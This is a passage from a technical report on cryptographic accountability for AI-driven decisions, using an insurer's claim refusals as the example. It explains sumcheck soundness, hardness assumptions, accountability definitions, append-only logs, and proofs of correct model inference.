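The true first polynomial is 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 rather than the claimed 5, so the cheater sends 3x + 1 instead. This passes the check because 1 + 4 = 5. The verifier picks r₁ = 5, where the cheater's polynomial gives 16 ≡ 2 (mod 7). The values of the next polynomial at 0 and 1 must therefore add up to 2, but the true values add up to 5 + 6 = 11 ≡ 4. The cheater sends 6x + 5, which passes because 5 + 11 = 16 ≡ 2. The verifier picks r₂ = 3, where this polynomial gives 23 ≡ 2,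 but f(5, 3) = 8 ≡ 1, so the verifier rejects.

If r₁ had been 0, the cheater would have escaped, because 3x + 1 and 2x + 1 are equal at x = 0 and it could then have answered honestly. Its chance of escaping is 1/7 in the first round and, if that fails, 1/7 in the second. The total is 13/49, or about 27%, and no strategy does better.

The same reasoning gives the general bound. A prover defending a false total must send a polynomial that differs from the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a randomly chosen point is one of them with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If the polynomials differ at the chosen point, the next round also starts from a false total. Over m rounds, the prover escapes detection with probability at most m·d/|F|, which is 2/7 in the example. The proof does not limit the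 prover's computing power, so the bound needs no hardness assumption.

The error bound shrinks as the field grows. For a sum of about a billion terms (m = 30) with d = 3, the bound is 90/|F|. With the 31-bit prime that Solberg uses for ordinary values, that is 1 in 24 million, which is too weak against a cheater who can retry. Sable therefore draws these random questions from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the bound to about 2⁻¹¹⁷.

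The GKR protocol checks a whole computation by applying sumcheck layer by layer, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the input. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) proves a bound for circuits that check entries in a Merkle tree. If layer i reads 2^sᵢ wires and the circuit has 2^s outputs, the verifier accepts invalid data with probability at most (s + Σ(8sᵢ + 1))/|F|. Doubling the size of a layer adds only 8 to the numerator.

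Sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts sumcheck to claims that a sum is approximately equal to a stated value. The verifier allows a tolerance δ in each round, and a cheating prover is less likely to succeed when the error in its original claim is larger relative to δ.

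### Where the assumptions enter

At the end of the example, the verifier computes f(5, 3) itself. A claimant can't do that for the insurer's model, because f contains the private weights. Even a verifier allowed to see the weights might not want to read many gigabytes to check one letter.

The remedy is a polynomial commitment, in which the provider commits to f before the first question and at the end reveals the single value f(r₁, …, rₘ) with evidence that it matches the commitment. A cheater who could break the binding would claim that f(5, 3) is 2. A short commitment is only computationally binding, so the proof becomes an argument at this step. Thaler describes this as the usual way to build such systems, starting with a protocol that is sound without hardness assumptions and then adding cryptography that forces the prover to follow it.

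In an interactive proof, the insurer would have to answer questions from every claimant. A transcript would convince only the person who had asked the questions, because the insurer could have agreed them in advance with a friendly verifier. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces each random question with a hash of everything sent so far, so the insurer can work out all the questions alone and publish a single message that anyone can check at any time. The transform suits sumcheck because the sumcheck verifier sends only random values.

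But a cheater can now see each question before publishing anything. In the example with remainders of 7, six different first polynomials give a false total of 5 and agree with the true polynomial at one point. The cheater can hash each one and look for a question that lands on its point of agreement. This succeeds about 60% of the time in the first round alone, compared with 1/7 in the live protocol. Solberg's general rule is that a cheater who computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most Q times the error of the interactive protocol, plus the chance of a hash collision. With an error of 2⁻¹¹⁷ and 2⁸⁰ hashes, this bound is about 2⁻³⁷.

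This rule requires the error to be small in every round. If a protocol repeats a weak check 100 times in sequence, and a cheater passes each check with probability one half, the cheater passes all 100 in a live exchange with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the cheater can retry each check until it passes before starting the next, which takes about 200 hashes in total.

The rule also applies in the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a perfectly random function. Rotem notes that some bounds in this model count only the cheater's queries to that function and need no hardness assumption. The guarantee needs an assumption again once a programmer replaces the random function with a real hash function. Rotem calls this step a heuristic because cryptographers have built contrived schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. Rotem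 wrote in 2023 that nobody had attacked a natural scheme with such a proof, but that was no longer safe to say in 2025.

### Ranking assumptions by how people can test them

Naor's paper begins with a cryptographer presenting a new signature scheme whose security rests on an assumption that may be no more than "this signature scheme is secure". Goldwasser and Kalai's *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015) similarly calls for hardness assumptions to be independent of the constructions that use them.

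Naor proposes to judge an assumption by how easily someone could show it to be false. The designer publishes a random challenge, and anyone who can break the assumption should be able to solve it. He calls an assumption:

- efficiently falsifiable if the challenge is short and its solution is quick to check, even when the assumption allows attackers only a tiny chance of success, ε;
- falsifiable if the challenge or the checking may grow in proportion to 1/ε or a power of it;
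- somewhat falsifiable if the designer may have to run the attacker's program to see whether it works.

The role of ε is easiest to see in factoring, which means splitting a number into its prime factors. Suppose one number in a trillion is easy to factor. Publishing one random number would almost never expose this weakness. Naor's solution is to publish a hash value and ask for two primes whose product has that hash. This short challenge covers a vast collection of numbers, so factoring is efficiently falsifiable. For the related RSA problem he found no such shortcut, and the designer might have to publish about a trillion instances.

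Some assumptions fit none of these categories. Under a knowledge assumption, anyone who produces a certain output must know the secret behind it. Refuting this would require showing that no program can extract the secret from the attacker's program, which cannot be done with a challenge.

The table extends the idea to everything an accountability layer might rely on, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to test.

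| Kind of assumption | Example | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hardness problem | Nobody can factor the product of two large random primes | The factors of a published challenge |
| Unproven mathematical conjecture | An error-correcting code inside the argument exposes cheating at a better rate than anyone has proved | A counterexample |
| Idealised model | SHA-256 behaves like a random function | Taken literally it is false already; an attack on a particular scheme would show that this matters |
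| Knowledge assumption | Whoever outputs a valid pair of numbers knows the exponent that links them | No known test |
| Trusted setup | Whoever generated the public values deleted the secret behind them | A leak of the secret; deletion leaves no evidence |
| Trusted party | The auditor follows the procedure, and the public log keeps every entry | Evidence of misconduct, which has to come from outside the cryptography |

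Designers can sometimes move up the table by changing what a guarantee relies on. Solberg, for instance, uses only proven bounds for the code in Sable. In a Pedersen scheme, designers can avoid a trusted setup by deriving h from the hash of a public phrase, so that nobody knows the exponent, but they then rely on the hash function.

Naor acknowledges that his categories ignore an assumption's history. An assumption that many people have tried to break for decades without success deserves more confidence than a new one in the same category. The categories show whether an assumption can build up such a record.

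### What Gentry and Wichs ruled out

Ideally, the insurer could publish one short message about its private model, with security based on the hardness of factoring or a similar problem. A theorem that Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved in 2011 is an obstacle to this. It concerns succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs), which are single messages much shorter than the statement being proved and the data that make it true. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) describes the theorem as a separation between SNARGs and falsifiable assumptions.

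The theorem rules out any black-box reduction that proves a SNARG for all of NP adaptively sound from a falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is false. It requires that NP contain sufficiently hard problems. NP is the class of statements, such as "a model with this commitment refuses this claim", that someone can check quickly given the right supporting data. Adaptive soundness holds even if the cheater chooses the false statement after seeing the system's public values. A black-box reduction uses the cheater only by running it, as the reduction for hash commitments did. An assumption is falsifiable here if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won.

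The proof shows that the reduction would itself refute the assumption it relies on. A cheater with unlimited computing power can find short proofs of false statements. Gentry and Wichs show that, because the proofs are short and false statements are hard to tell from true ones, the cheater can choose its output so that no efficient program can distinguish it from true statements with honest proofs. Given this cheater, the reduction solves the supposedly hard problem. If the cheater is replaced with an efficient program that supplies true statements and honest proofs, the reduction behaves the same way and still solves the problem. The reduction and the new program are both efficient, so the problem is not hard. This substitution works only because the cheater chooses its own statements, which is why the theorem is about adaptive soundness.

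Secure SNARGs may well exist despite the theorem, which does not cover proofs in the random oracle model, knowledge assumptions, interactive arguments, or reductions that examine the cheater's code. It also does not rule out SNARGs for narrower classes of statements, and researchers have built some for ordinary deterministic computations from standard assumptions. A claim about an open model and a public input can be expressed as such a computation, but a claim about the insurer's hidden weights is a general NP statement. This helps explain why practical systems for private models rely on random oracles or knowledge assumptions.

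*Quantum Black-Box Separations* (Alagic, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, 2024) points to recent SNARGs that avoid the obstacle by meeting a weaker but still meaningful form of adaptive soundness. Chen and Jin find partial barriers even to proving security against cheaters who must choose the false statement in advance. These barriers hold when the public setup string is shorter than the supporting data, but only for certain kinds of reductions and under further hardness assumptions.

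### What "unconditional" never covers

Unconditional bounds still depend on good randomness. If the cheater in the sumcheck example knows beforehand that r₁ will be 5, it can send 5x as its first polynomial. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 5, and its value at 5 is 25, which equals the true value, 4, modulo 7. The cheater can then answer honestly for the remaining rounds and always pass. The one-time pad also fails if the insurer uses one coin flip for two decisions, because anyone who sees both encrypted bits learns whether the decisions were the same.

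The bounds also apply only to the protocol as specified, and a program may not follow the specification. In the sumcheck example, the false total passed both rounds, and only the last comparison exposed it. A verifier program that omitted that comparison would accept every such cheat. Kim observes that when a circuit lacks a necessary check, the protocol always proves a weaker statement than intended, and enlarging the field does not fix this.

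A correct program can still prove the wrong statement. In arithmetic modulo 7, invoices for 5 and 4 add up to 2, so sumcheck can correctly establish that their total is within a limit of 3, even though the real total is 9. Solberg's prime is much larger than 7, but the sums inside a language model can come within a factor of two of it, so Sable includes bounds that keep every value from wrapping around.

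Finally, no bound covers false inputs, such as the plumber's invoice for work that never happened.

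## The view that accountability should rest on records no one can later deny

When a claimant takes an insurer to court, the judge needs to know who did what in that case, and when, but doesn't need proof that the insurer decided every other claim correctly. People who favour record-based accountability want the technical layer to work the same way. The insurer records each decision in a form it cannot later change or disown, and others examine only the disputed decisions.

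*AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) contrasts accountability with preventive security, which aims to make violations impossible. Under accountability, a dishonest party may break a rule, but it leaves evidence that identifies it. This weaker aim can be more efficient to achieve and need fewer assumptions. The paper's example is a modified version of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain with known members. Preventing members from ending up with conflicting histories normally requires an honest majority and a protocol that tolerates dishonest participants. The modified version uses a simpler protocol that tolerates only crashes, and it can identify whoever caused a conflict without an honest majority.

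Records are also quick to produce. In tests of the receipt system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, recording a policy decision and signing a receipt took about 0.14 milliseconds on a desktop-class chip. Waiting for the storage device to confirm the write raised this to 16 milliseconds and limited the system to about 240 decisions a second, or 20 million a day. An earlier version included a zero-knowledge circuit, which the new version drops because it had nothing to do with the decisions. The paper acknowledges that a signature proves that a key signed a statement, not that a model ran correctly.

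### A judge that never blames the innocent

*Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives a general definition of accountability that covers voting, auctions and contract signing. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) summarises it. The definition centres on a judge, meaning a fixed procedure that takes the evidence and outputs a verdict. Anyone who has the evidence can usually run this procedure.

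A run is one complete execution of the system, including whatever the cheaters did. The goal γ is the set of runs that went as they should. A verdict combines statements of the form dis(a), meaning "party a did not follow its procedure", using "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The designer then writes accountability constraints:

α ⇒ ψ₁ | ψ₂ | … | ψₖ

Here α is a set of runs in which the goal failed, and each ψ is a verdict. In every run in α, the judge must output a verdict that implies at least one of the ψs. The system is accountable if it meets two conditions against every efficient adversary:

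- The judge is fair, which means that it blames an honest party only with negligible probability.
- The probability that the judge fails to give a required verdict is at most δ, plus a negligible amount.

The number δ is the tolerance. The definition is much stricter about false blame than about missed culprits, because detection often depends on people who may not check.

Suppose the goal is that every refusal appears in the log exactly as the insurer sent it. The parties are the insurer I, the log operator L and the claimant C. The constraint α ⇒ dis(I) | dis(L) requires the judge to blame the insurer or the log operator specifically, though it may blame different parties in different runs. Küsters and Müller call this individual accountability. The constraint α ⇒ dis(I) ∨ dis(L) ∨ dis(C) lets the judge conclude only that one of the three misbehaved, so the verdict doesn't give the claimant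 a specific party to sue.

Verifiability is weaker than accountability. Its judge only accepts or rejects a run, and the system is verifiable if the judge accepts a failed run with probability at most δ. A rejection is equivalent to the verdict "somebody misbehaved", which is why Küsters and colleagues could prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. The one-time authentication tag from the previous section has the same weakness, because it exposes a forgery without showing a court who wrote the letter.

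The definition leaves the designer to decide who deserves blame for what. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that a judge should not blame a party whose deviation had nothing to do with the failure. It adds that the 2010 framework has no formal rule for this. For example, if the insurer's clock ran two minutes fast on the day the log operator deleted an entry, the verdict "the insurer deviated" is true but useless. In 2017, Küsters and Müller described the general problem of working out who caused a failure as unsolved.

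Signing every message doesn't guarantee accountability for correct results. Graf and colleagues give the example of election servers that sign everything they send, but nobody can tell from the messages whether they counted all the votes. An insurer's signature on "model M refused this claim" likewise shows that the insurer made the statement, but not that the statement is true. If the record fixes the model, the claim file and the random seed, an auditor can check a disputed decision by opening the commitments, repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Graf and colleagues provide for a "mandated judge", an auditor who sees evidence that the parties would not publish. Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi define a log that lets an auditor verify that both the result and the random choices were correct, without exposing secret inputs or making future random choices predictable.

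### Combining accountable parts

The insurer's system depends on other services, such as a log, a timestamp service and a registry of keys. Even if each part is accountable on its own, the whole system may not be. Universal composability is a method for proving that a service stays secure when combined with others. The designer describes an ideal service that is secure by definition, then proves that the real one behaves like it in any environment. Any larger system that is secure with the ideal service is therefore secure with the real one.

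Graf and colleagues adapt this method to accountability. In their ideal service, the adversary can turn off a protected property only by supplying a verdict that blames parties who really are corrupt. A property can also have two layers of protection. While some assumption holds, such as an honest majority, nobody can break the property. After the assumption fails, a cheater can break it only by supplying such a verdict.

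The judges of different parts also have to share information. Suppose regional servers keep signed copies of the insurer's log and pass them to claimants, and a claimant in Leeds receives a different history from one in York. A higher judge who sees only the two copies cannot tell whether a regional server or the central log is at fault. Graf and colleagues let the central log's judge issue a "judicial report" containing the correct history. The higher judge compares each signed copy with the report and blames the server whose copy differs. Graf and colleagues prove that the combined system still identifies individual culprits, however many layers of servers it has.

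Combining systems sometimes makes blame less specific. Graf and colleagues also study certificates, which are signed statements by an authority that a key belongs to a particular party. Public logs list the certificates, and each party watches for any in its name that it never requested. Only that party knows whether it made the request, so if it complains, no one else can rule out that it is lying. When Graf and colleagues built a key-exchange protocol on top of this system, the verdict weakened from "this authority misbehaved" to "this authority or the complaining party misbehaved".

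If the insurer says that it never requested the certificate behind a signed refusal, the court again has two suspects. Graf and colleagues limit this problem with a waiting period. If every party checks the logs hourly and messages take at most an hour, each party will find a false certificate within three hours, so others accept only certificates that are at least three hours old. An insurer that raised no complaint during the waiting period has a much weaker excuse later.

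### Proof-carrying output

Avni and colleagues' proof-carrying output combines records that no one can later deny with a check of the answer. It extends proof-carrying code, a 1997 idea that *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) also takes as its model. In proof-carrying code, an untrusted supplier must provide a proof that the program meets the user's safety policy, whereas Avni and colleagues ask for a proof about each answer.

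A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. For signed inputs x and an output y, the pair complies if φ(x, y) = 1. Suppose the rule is that the insurer must refuse claims filed more than 60 days after the damage. The plumber's signed report dates the burst pipe to 3 March, and the claim arrived on 6 May, which is 64 days later. The decision then goes as follows:

1. The AI system returns "refuse", with a proof that this output follows from the signed documents under the rule.
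2. Independent validators check the proof with a proof assistant such as Rocq, a program that checks each logical step.
3. The insurer commits to the full record and adds the commitment to an append-only log.
4. The insurer sends the refusal letter.
5. If an audit follows, the insurer opens the commitment and reveals the proof.

The commitment covers six items, and each removes a possible excuse.

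| Committed item | In the burst-pipe claim | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The claim form and signed documents | "The file had a different page 3" |
| Specification | Version 8 of the rules, with its 60-day limit | "We applied version 7" |
| Output | Refuse | "We never refused" |
| Validator version | The exact release of the proof checker | "We checked it with other software" |
| Timestamp | 6 May, 10:14 | "We decided on 5 May" |
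| Proof | The steps from the two dates to the refusal | "We had another reason" |

The validator version matters because software changes. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for coordinating clinical care, also records the evaluator's version so that an auditor can reconstruct a decision with the program that made it instead of a later build.

The list does not include the model, so the record would still pass every check if the insurer replaced its certified model with a cheaper one. The swap hardly matters for a 60-day limit, because the refusal is right or wrong regardless of which program produced it. It matters much more for questions that no formal rule settles, such as whether the damage looks like a slow leak, because the claimant then relies on the auditor's approval of one particular model.

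The insurer could add a hash of the model. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the system in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models directly on graphics chips, up to 269 times faster than its baseline. However, *Sentry* assumes that whoever runs the hashing is honest, so a dishonest insurer could still hash the certified model and run another.

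### How the properties add up to non-repudiation

Avni and colleagues list four properties of their layer: binding, hiding, temporal ordering and audit correctness. Together these give non-repudiation, so the insurer cannot later deny the decision. A formal proof alone does not provide this, because it can show that a refusal follows from the rules but not whether or when the insurer relied on the proof.

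Binding, which stops the insurer from swapping the record later, requires collision resistance if the commitment is a hash.

Hiding requires a fresh random string in each commitment and either a computational assumption or a statistically hiding scheme. It makes logging practical but does not itself prevent denial. An insurer that had to publish medical details to log a decision would have a good reason not to log it.

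Temporal ordering establishes that the record existed before the insurer acted, but it requires trust in the timestamp service and the log. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log for the actions of AI agents in which an outside service timestamps a hash of each batch of records. If a provider qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation issues the timestamp, the law presumes that the batch is intact.

A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. The insurer could still have sent the letter before making the record, or logged both an approval and a refusal at 10:14 to open whichever suits it later. Putting the log's receipt and the entry's position in the letter solves both problems, because the insurer cannot write such a letter until the entry exists, and the letter points to only one entry.

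Audit correctness means that an auditor who opens the record correctly determines whether the output complied. It requires an honest auditor and a proof checker that accepts no false proofs, although proof assistants do contain errors.

The record also has to be traceable to the insurer, since anyone could post a commitment to a public log. A signature links the record to the insurer if nobody can forge it and the key belongs to the insurer. The insurer could still try to deny an awkward refusal by leaking its own key and blaming a thief. The timestamp helps because a court can disregard any theft that the insurer reported only after the signature was in the log.

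Signatures can also harm the people who make them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a design for recording public input into AI governance, warns that signatures put privacy at risk and can expose people to coercion, so it allows pseudonyms or a steward's signature. The insurer could similarly sign as a company without naming the claims handler. The claimant would lose nothing, but the log would not show who inside the company made the decision.

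### Append-only logs and their witnesses

Suppose the insurer's log has eight entries in a Merkle tree. The hash h₁₂ covers entries 1 and 2, h₁₂₃₄ covers the first four, and so on. The log operator signs and publishes the hash at the top, called the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. A claimant whose refusal is entry 6 receives h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The claimant hashes the refusal to get h₆, combines h₅ with h₆ to get h₅₆, combines h₅₆ with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈, and combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the published root, the refusal is in the log.

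A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor saved the root of a six-entry log, which was the hash of h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆. The operator now supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two values and the new root from all three. Altering entry 3 in between would have changed h₁₂₃₄, and no set of values could then produce both roots without a hash collision. For a million entries, either kind of proof needs only about twenty hashes.

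The operator's signature has to cover the number of entries in the log. The Merkle tree in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* repeats the last hash when a level has an odd number of hashes, so a log with entries A, B, C has the same root as one with entries A, B, C, C. The system therefore signs the count and checks each proof against it.

None of this prevents the operator from keeping two logs. The insurer could show the claimant a history that includes the refusal and show the auditor one without it. Each history would have its own signed roots and valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so the deception can be detected only if someone compares the roots. Two signed roots that no consistency proof can connect are conclusive evidence against the operator and satisfy the strictest form of the 2010 definition.

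Independent witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Claimants and auditors accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With n witnesses and q required signatures, two conflicting histories need 2q signatures, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the insurer can get both histories accepted by corrupting one witness. With four required, it has to corrupt three, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

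Graf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about certificate logs, which they have to treat as trusted because a malicious log can hide entries from its monitors. They suggest requiring t logs to approve each certificate, which is secure as long as at most t − 1 are malicious. This does not require a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* describes a signed log inside an organisation as sufficient, with regular copies of its latest hash sent to an outside transparency service if needed.

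### Decisions that never reach the log

The strongest objection to this view is that an insurer can avoid creating the record at all. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator, but hashes and timestamps can show only that nothing has disappeared since a checkpoint, not that every decision was logged.

The reply relies on the claimants, who can challenge the insurer with any signed refusal letter that has no matching entry. Its effectiveness depends on how many claimants check. If 5% of them check and the insurer omits 20 refusals, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 omissions, that chance falls to 0.6%. This probability is the tolerance δ in the formal definition.

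If an insurer refuses a claim by telephone or never answers, the claimant has no letter. The rules can make silence a violation by requiring a logged decision within, say, 30 days of each logged claim. But the claim has to reach the log without going through the insurer. Otherwise the insurer can deny receiving it, and the judge can conclude only that either the insurer or the claimant is lying.

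Individual checks can also succeed while the overall record is false. Küsters and Müller describe "clash attacks" on voting systems, in which two people who voted for the same candidate receive identical receipts. Both find the same entry on the public board, and the cheater uses the spare entry for a different vote. An insurer whose entries contain only the outcome, the rule version and the hour could similarly direct fifty claimants to one refusal, so an auditor would count one refusal instead of fifty. Including a commitment to each claimant's file in the entry prevents this, provided claimants check that the entry opens to their own file.

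### Faithful records of bad decisions

Even a perfect record of an insurer's unjust refusal does not repair the claimant's kitchen. Defenders answer that the prospect of being identified changes behaviour. According to Graf and colleagues, this holds when honest participation is worthwhile after subtracting the cost of disclosing evidence and the losses from false accusations, and pays at least as well as cheating does after penalties. If each wrongful refusal saves the insurer £4,000 and one victim in 50 proves the case, the penalty per proven case must be at least £200,000. Courts and regulators set the penalty, and it may be too low to deter cheating even when the evidence is excellent.

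Avni and colleagues require a check before anyone acts, which can stop a refusal that breaks the formal rule. But their guarantee does not cover false inputs, wrong rules or free-form prose.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that institutions sign attestations of the facts on which an automated decision depends, so that anyone can later check the signatures and re-evaluate the policy. A plumber can still sign a false invoice, but the signature identifies who vouched for it, which is what a system built on accountability aims for. Someone still has to discover that the work was never done.

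Similarly, when a rule is bad, the record identifies its version and the authority that published it. The claimant then knows whose rule to challenge, but the refusal stands in the meantime.

Prose is harder, because a person or program has to translate it into formal facts. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the records into logic, and a solver makes the decision and identifies the conditions that would reverse it. The paper proves that the decision and its explanation are correct relative to the translation, but acknowledges that the model may translate wrongly. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes machine-checked certificates for the steps around a language model. It leaves a test of how many errors they catch, measured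 against a panel of experts, to a later stage of research.

In the insurer's case, a claimant might write that the pipe "had been dripping for a while", and the model might translate this as "gradual leak: yes", which the policy excludes. The proof of the refusal would be valid. The claimant is protected because the record includes the translated line, which they can read and dispute.

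## The view that each computation should carry a mathematical proof

With signed records alone, someone with access to the insurer's private model must repeat a disputed calculation to check it. People who favour proofs of computation want each answer to come with a proof that the committed model produced it from the stated input. Claimants could then check the proof themselves, even years later, without seeing the model.

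The case for this approach is that a proof requires less trust than other evidence. Solberg lists three alternatives that a provider could attach to an answer: a statement from trusted hardware, which requires faith in a chip maker; a repeat of the calculation by other parties, which requires an honest party who holds the weights; and a statistical fingerprint of the calculation, which gives only an approximate check. A proof has none of these limitations. Even if the insurer bribed the log's witnesses, extracted the keys from its chips and owned the building where everything runs, it could not pass off a false statement, except with a tiny stated probability, unless it broke a mathematical assumption that the designers wrote down. The claimant still needs the right commitment and input tokens, as Sable's trust anchors require.

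Until recently, the computation required limited such proofs to small models. ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues published in 2024, lets a company commit to its training data and weights, prove that training on the data produced the weights, and answer an auditor's questions with further proofs. It worked for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving inference (running a trained model to get an answer) was historically many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, but researchers have been closing this gap over the past two years.

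### From weights to proof

In Sable, the provider commits to the weights once, when the model is released. The commitment is a hash of Merkle trees built over the encoded weights, and the provider can reuse it for any number of proofs.

The proof works with whole numbers, so the provider also needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. On a graphics chip (GPU), the order depends on the software and on how many requests the chip processes together, so there may be no single answer for a proof to confirm. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism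 in LLM Inference* points out that online models give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token.

Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model in which every rounding has exactly one correct result. The weights and the inputs to matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Tables of whole numbers replace curved functions such as the exponential.

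The prover runs this version and commits to the intermediate values. Running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, produces about 600 billion of these values. The full record would fill several terabytes, so Sable commits to it one layer at a time, keeps only the values that pass between layers, and recalculates the rest when the proof needs them.

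Next come the checks, starting with matrix products, where a cheater might alter a single entry. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random multipliers, say 2 and 3 for the rows of A, and 1 and 4 for the columns of B:

- The rows of A combine to 2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (11, 16).
- The columns of B combine to 1·(5, 7) + 4·(6, 8) = (29, 39).
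- Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 11·29 + 16·39 = 943.
- The same multipliers applied to C give 2·1·19 + 2·4·22 + 3·1·43 + 3·4·50 = 943.

If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the last total would be 955. Several changes could cancel out, but only for rare choices of the multipliers, which the prover learns only after committing to C. Since 943 is a sum of products, sumcheck can verify it without the verifier reading either matrix. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion products, whereas forming the combinations takes about 75 million.

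Sumcheck handles only addition and multiplication, so rounding needs another method. To round 29/8 to 4, the prover shows that 29 + 4 = 8·4 + 1, where the remainder, 1, is between 0 and 7. Claiming that the answer is 3 would require a remainder of 9. The protocol therefore only has to check that every remainder appears in a table of permitted values. For the exponential, the table holds pairs of inputs and outputs, and the protocol uses random coefficients to combine each pair into one number.

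A method called LogUp checks billions of these lookups together. Imagine a table that contains only 2 and 5, and a prover who looked up 2, 5 and 5. The prover commits to the counts, which are one and two. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) = 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 5).

If a prover used the forbidden value 3, the left side would include the term 1/(Z − 3), and no counts on the right could make the two sides equal for more than a few values of Z.

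Because the arithmetic is modular, a forbidden value disappears from the sum if the number of times it is used is a multiple of the prime. Modulo 7, for example, seven uses of the value 3 contribute 7/(Z − 3), which equals 0. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times the number needed to exploit this. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into 726 groups, each smaller than the prime and with its own counts.

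All these checks end in claims about committed data, such as the value that a polynomial built from one layer's weights takes at a random point. The prover supports these claims by opening its commitments at random positions. Before committing, it encoded each list of numbers with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores that polynomial's values at twice as many points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than half the points, so changing even one number in the list alters more than half of the encoding. The verifier inspects 153 random positions. In Solberg's analysis, a cheater passes each inspection with probability at most about 0.717, and all 153 with probability at most about 2⁻⁷³·⁴.

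### Sable's bound in numbers

Because Sable uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, Solberg's bound depends on Q, the number of hashes that the cheater computes during the attack. If no weights that match the commitment would give the stated answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most

Q · 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ + O(Q²/2²⁵⁶).

The table below uses 1 for the constant factor that the O in the collision term omits. For scale, it also shows how long a machine computing ten billion hashes a second would take.

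| Hashes computed (Q) | Time needed | First term | Collision term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 2 minutes | 2⁻⁶³·⁴, or 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2⁻¹⁷⁶ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 58 years | 2⁻³⁹·⁴, or 1 in 730 billion | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| 2⁸⁰ | 3.8 million years | 2⁻²³·⁴, or 1 in 11 million | 2⁻⁹⁶ |

The exponent 103.4 comes from the 153 inspections plus a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which positions the verifier will inspect. The puzzle takes about 2³⁰ hashes. An honest prover solves it once, but a cheater has to solve it again for every attempt, so 2⁶⁴ hashes allow only 2³⁴ attempts, each with a success probability of 2⁻⁷³·⁴. Without the puzzle, the bound for 2⁶⁴ hashes would be about 1 in 680.

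A proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 510,000 random questions. The theorem uses the largest error for any one question rather than the sum of the errors, because each hash lets the cheater try only one question and Q already counts the tries. The next largest error, for the lookups, is 2⁻¹⁰³·⁹.

Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers the exact way Sable combines encodings of different lengths, so this step relies on a combination of several known results. Its estimated error is 2⁻¹⁶³·⁶, which leaves plenty of room if the combination is somewhat less tight than Solberg calculates, but not if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

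### Adding up the errors of separate layers

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) bounds the error differently, by proving each layer of the model separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. A false final answer requires a fault somewhere in this chain, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the chain's parts.

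A model with 32 layers has 34 parts, counting the stages that read the input and produce the output. Wang allows an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ for a false proof of each part, and twice that for a break in the commitments around it. The total is 34 · 3 · 2⁻¹²⁸ = 102 · 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

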